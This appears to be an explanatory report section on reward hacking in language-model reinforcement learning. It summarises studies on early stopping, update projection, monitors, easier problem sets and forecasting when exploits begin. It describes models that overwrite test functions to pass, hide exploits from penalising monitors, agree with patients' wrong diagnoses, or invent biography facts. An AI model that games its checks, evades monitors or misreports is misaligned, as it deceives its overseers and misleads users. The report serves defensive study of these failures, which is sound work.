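Worst-case training can make a policy worse if r is wrong. In a traffic simulation, the starting policy had a true reward of −1,004. Training with r at 0.3 or 0.4 improved this to −750 and −733, but every other value tried from 0.1 to 0.8 made the policy worse than it was before training. Liu and colleagues choose r by the worst-case result, which doesn't require the true reward, and in this simulation they chose 0.3. Developers could also estimate r from trusted scores. They would need about 270 scores to estimate a correlation of 0.4 to within roughly 0.1.

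### Adding terms to the reward

Developers sometimes respond to a plateau by adding partial credit for answers that are nearly right. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain how this can slow learning. In the simplest version of their model, the push that training gives an answer y is

π(y) × (reward of y − average reward)

where π(y) is the current probability of the answer. A common answer with a fairly good reward can therefore get a stronger push than a rare answer with the best one. In this invented example, the average reward is 0.16 with partial credit and 0.01 without it.

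| Answer | Probability | Push with half credit for partly right answers | Push without partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully right | 1% | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Partly right | 30% | 0.102 | −0.003 |
| Wrong | 69% | −0.110 | −0.007 |

With partial credit, the push towards partly right answers is about twelve times as strong as the push towards fully right ones. If training continues under the same equation, nearly all answers are soon partly right, and the chance of a fully right answer falls to less than half its starting value before recovering. By then the average reward is close to 0.5, so partly right answers get almost no push either way, and progress nearly stops.

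Shang and colleagues prove that such a stall can last arbitrarily long, assuming a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified policy. A reward that wrongly gives mediocre answers a low score can therefore speed up learning. The stall is a risk when the starting model is much more likely to give partly right answers than fully right ones. But if the model never gives a fully right answer, a reward without partial credit leaves it with nothing to learn from, so partial credit may still be the better choice.

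A bonus for speed can also change which behaviour scores best. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to gain administrator access on test machines. One version of their reward gives 1 for success and −1 for failure, plus a bonus on success of

1 − rounds used / rounds allowed

Suppose the limit is 20 rounds. A careful policy that succeeds 95 percent of the time in 16 rounds earns an average reward of 0.95 × 1.2 − 0.05 = 1.09. A hasty one that succeeds 80 percent of the time in 4 rounds earns 0.80 × 1.8 − 0.20 = 1.24. Without the bonus, the careful policy would earn more, 0.90 compared with 0.60. A model can also use fewer rounds by issuing more commands in each one, which may not save any time.

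Normann and colleagues were aware of these risks and tested each extra term separately before combining them. They chose a bonus based on the running time of the model and its tools. The final model succeeded within 20 rounds in 93.3 percent of runs, up from 79.2 percent before reinforcement learning, so an efficiency bonus does not have to make a model less reliable.

### Stopping early and restricting updates

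If true reward rises and then falls, the simplest remedy is to keep a version of the model from before the fall. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give an example of how much true reward this can preserve. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 mathematics problems, with a loophole in the prompts. Under ordinary training, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. True reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass over the data, and reached zero after two.

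Stopping training at the peak would have kept the 0.505. Developers need trusted scores for several saved versions to find that peak. Stopping doesn't change the reward, so continuing the run would carry the same risk.

Deng and colleagues tried to continue training a model without it learning the exploit. They had noticed that training changed the weights differently when the model learned the exploit. In a run without the loophole, the main direction of change at step 80 had a similarity of about 0.8 to the direction at step 20 (1 means identical). In a run where the model learned the exploit, the similarity was about 0.2 lower on average, and below 0.1 in some layers.

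One method starts with a short supervised run on clean data and records the main directions in which the weights change. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each update that lies along those directions. If an update is (3, 4) and the only recorded direction is the first axis, the weights change by (3, 0). When there are several directions, the method emphasizes those that mattered most in the clean run.

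| Training method | Peak true reward | After one pass | After two passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The results after two passes are far better than those of ordinary training, but at most 0.024 better than those of a perfectly timed stop. They may also overstate the method's benefit, because two passes take about 190 steps at the batch size Deng and colleagues report, and the runs with five and ten directions stayed free of the exploit only until about step 200. The run with one direction stayed free of it for all 400 steps. Discarding part of each update may also slow training, and a run with a lower learning rate would show how much of the delay in the exploit comes from that.

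Deng and colleagues tested one model and call their study preliminary. Their method also relies on the clean data covering everything the model needs to learn. If the intended task needs a kind of change that the clean run didn't make, the projection removes that change too.

### Monitors and easier problems

Developers can leave the flaw in place and make exploiting it less rewarding. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, with a reward of 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The model could get full reward by writing its own version of the test function. A monitor looked for this and deducted 3 points from each answer it flagged.

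Suppose the monitor is right 90 percent of the time, its mistakes are random, and the model solves 35 percent of problems honestly. The average rewards are

exploiting the tests: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest work: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

so honest work pays better. With a monitor that is right 70 percent of the time, exploiting pays 1.4 and honest work only 0.65. The two are equal when the monitor's accuracy is 1 − h/2, where h is the honest success rate. A model that solves 35 percent of problems therefore needs a monitor with an accuracy above 82.5 percent, while 65 percent would do for a model that solves 70 percent of them.

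Penalising detected exploits can also teach a model to hide them, so a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work. In the programming task, most runs with a simple penalty still ended with the model using exploits.

Wong and colleagues did better in two other tasks by using a stronger judging model as the monitor, flagging more answers, and replacing some hard problems with easier ones. In a medical task, the model had learned to agree with patients who suggested a wrong diagnosis. The improved monitor reduced this by 23.2 percentage points compared with no monitor, to about the level of training without the flaw, and did not lower performance. In a task where the model invented facts to make biographies more detailed, the improved monitor reduced the problem by 86.2 points, while the simple one had no effect. A monitor that read the model's internal activity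 reduced it by only 9 points. They conclude that no method in their experiments fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance.

Easier problems helped even without a monitor. All ten unmonitored runs learned the exploit on the original programming problems, which the untrained model solved about 20 percent of the time. Only six of ten did on an easier set of the same size, which it solved 49 percent of the time. Exploitation also began about 70 steps later on average. When tested on the same problems, models trained on the easier set solved about 4 percentage points more. The results hardly changed when Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the easier runs to 800 steps, so the easier set seems to have done more than delay the exploit. However, ten runs per setting is a small sample, and easy problems may leave a model with less to learn.

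### Forecasting when exploitation will start

Even if an exploit will eventually spread, developers may be able to choose a training recipe that gives the model more time to learn first. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict the *onset* of exploitation, which they define as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the flaw.

For each training problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit, and any other failure. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities for all the problems. It estimates the size of these adjustments from real training runs, including how much an exploit on one problem makes exploits on others more likely. Running the full simulation requires no language-model training.

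They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on a model with 4 billion. The predictions were off by 11.3 percent on average. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict five others of the same recipe gave a larger error, 23.5 percent, because onset varies so much between runs.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva then used the simulator to compare orderings of the same problems. They tested four promising orderings in real training, together with four standard ones. Onset came 96.6 percent later on average with the chosen orderings. Accuracy before onset, counting only correct answers without exploits, was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms.

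Training on easy problems first and hard ones later made exploitation start earlier than many of the alternatives did. This order leaves the hard problems for the end of the run, where correct answers are rare and an exploit can earn a larger share of the reward. Using an easier mix of problems throughout the run avoids this.

Sampling more answers per problem also made exploitation start earlier. If an exploit appears in 1 percent of answers, a group of 16 answers has a 15 percent chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 47 percent chance. Larger groups are also more likely to include rare correct answers, so developers who enlarge them to help with hard problems may speed up the discovery of exploits too.

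The simulator needs a program that can distinguish exploits from honest solutions, and it can't predict exploits that the program misses. Delaying exploits also leaves the loophole open. The delay is useful when combined with an early stop, because developers can then stop at a later and better version of the model.

### How much trusted information each remedy needs

One objection to these remedies is that they require a reliable source of judgements, which the developers lack. Developers who had one could train on it directly, and the rest seem to have no remedy.

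Two companies could have the same model, data and proxy but want different things from the model. Any method that uses only those three will give both companies the same result, which can't be the best one for both unless it happens to suit both goals. The method also needs information about which goal is intended.

But this information can be much smaller than a training set. The label counts in this table are rough estimates from standard sampling formulas, except those from the experiments.

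| Remedy | What the developers must be able to trust | Approximate amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh judgements | The raters | New comparisons in every round. Small reward models needed about 2,000 to do better than chance |
| Correcting checker errors | The estimated error rates | 250 known right answers, and 140 known wrong ones if the method also needs the false positive rate |
| Ensemble | The original labels | No new labels |
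| Worst-case training | The estimated correlation | 270 scores of the starting model's answers |
| Early stopping | The test used to compare versions | 460 labels per saved version to detect a five-point difference |
| Projection | The clean data | Enough for a short supervised run |
| Monitor | The monitor's judgement | Enough labelled answers to set its threshold, with repeated checks during training |
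| Easier problems | The estimated difficulty | The starting model's success rate on each problem |
| Forecasting onset | The program that detects exploits | Roughly 600,000 automatically labelled answers from ten small runs |

A few hundred trusted labels are enough to estimate an error rate or choose between saved versions of a model, but far too few to replace the reward in a run that scores tens of thousands of answers. Egashira and colleagues found that exact checkers can also help when used sparingly. Using one in just one of every ten training steps removed most of the plateau in some cases.

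The remedies that need no new labels each depend on an assumption. An ensemble of reward models helps if its members make different mistakes. Easier problems help if the model can earn the reward by solving them and would otherwise exploit a flaw in the reward. Neither assumption holds when the original labels favour the wrong behaviour and every reward model learns to favour it too.

Trusted measurements also go out of date as the policy changes, so Cai and colleagues keep re-estimating the false negative rate during training. Suppose the checker accepts 300 of the latest 1,000 answers and rejects 700. If the second model reviews 70 of the rejected answers and overturns 10 rejections, about 100 of the 700 were probably right, and the estimated false negative rate is 100/(100 + 300), or 25 percent. This estimate assumes that the accepted answers were right and that the second model's verdicts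 are reliable.
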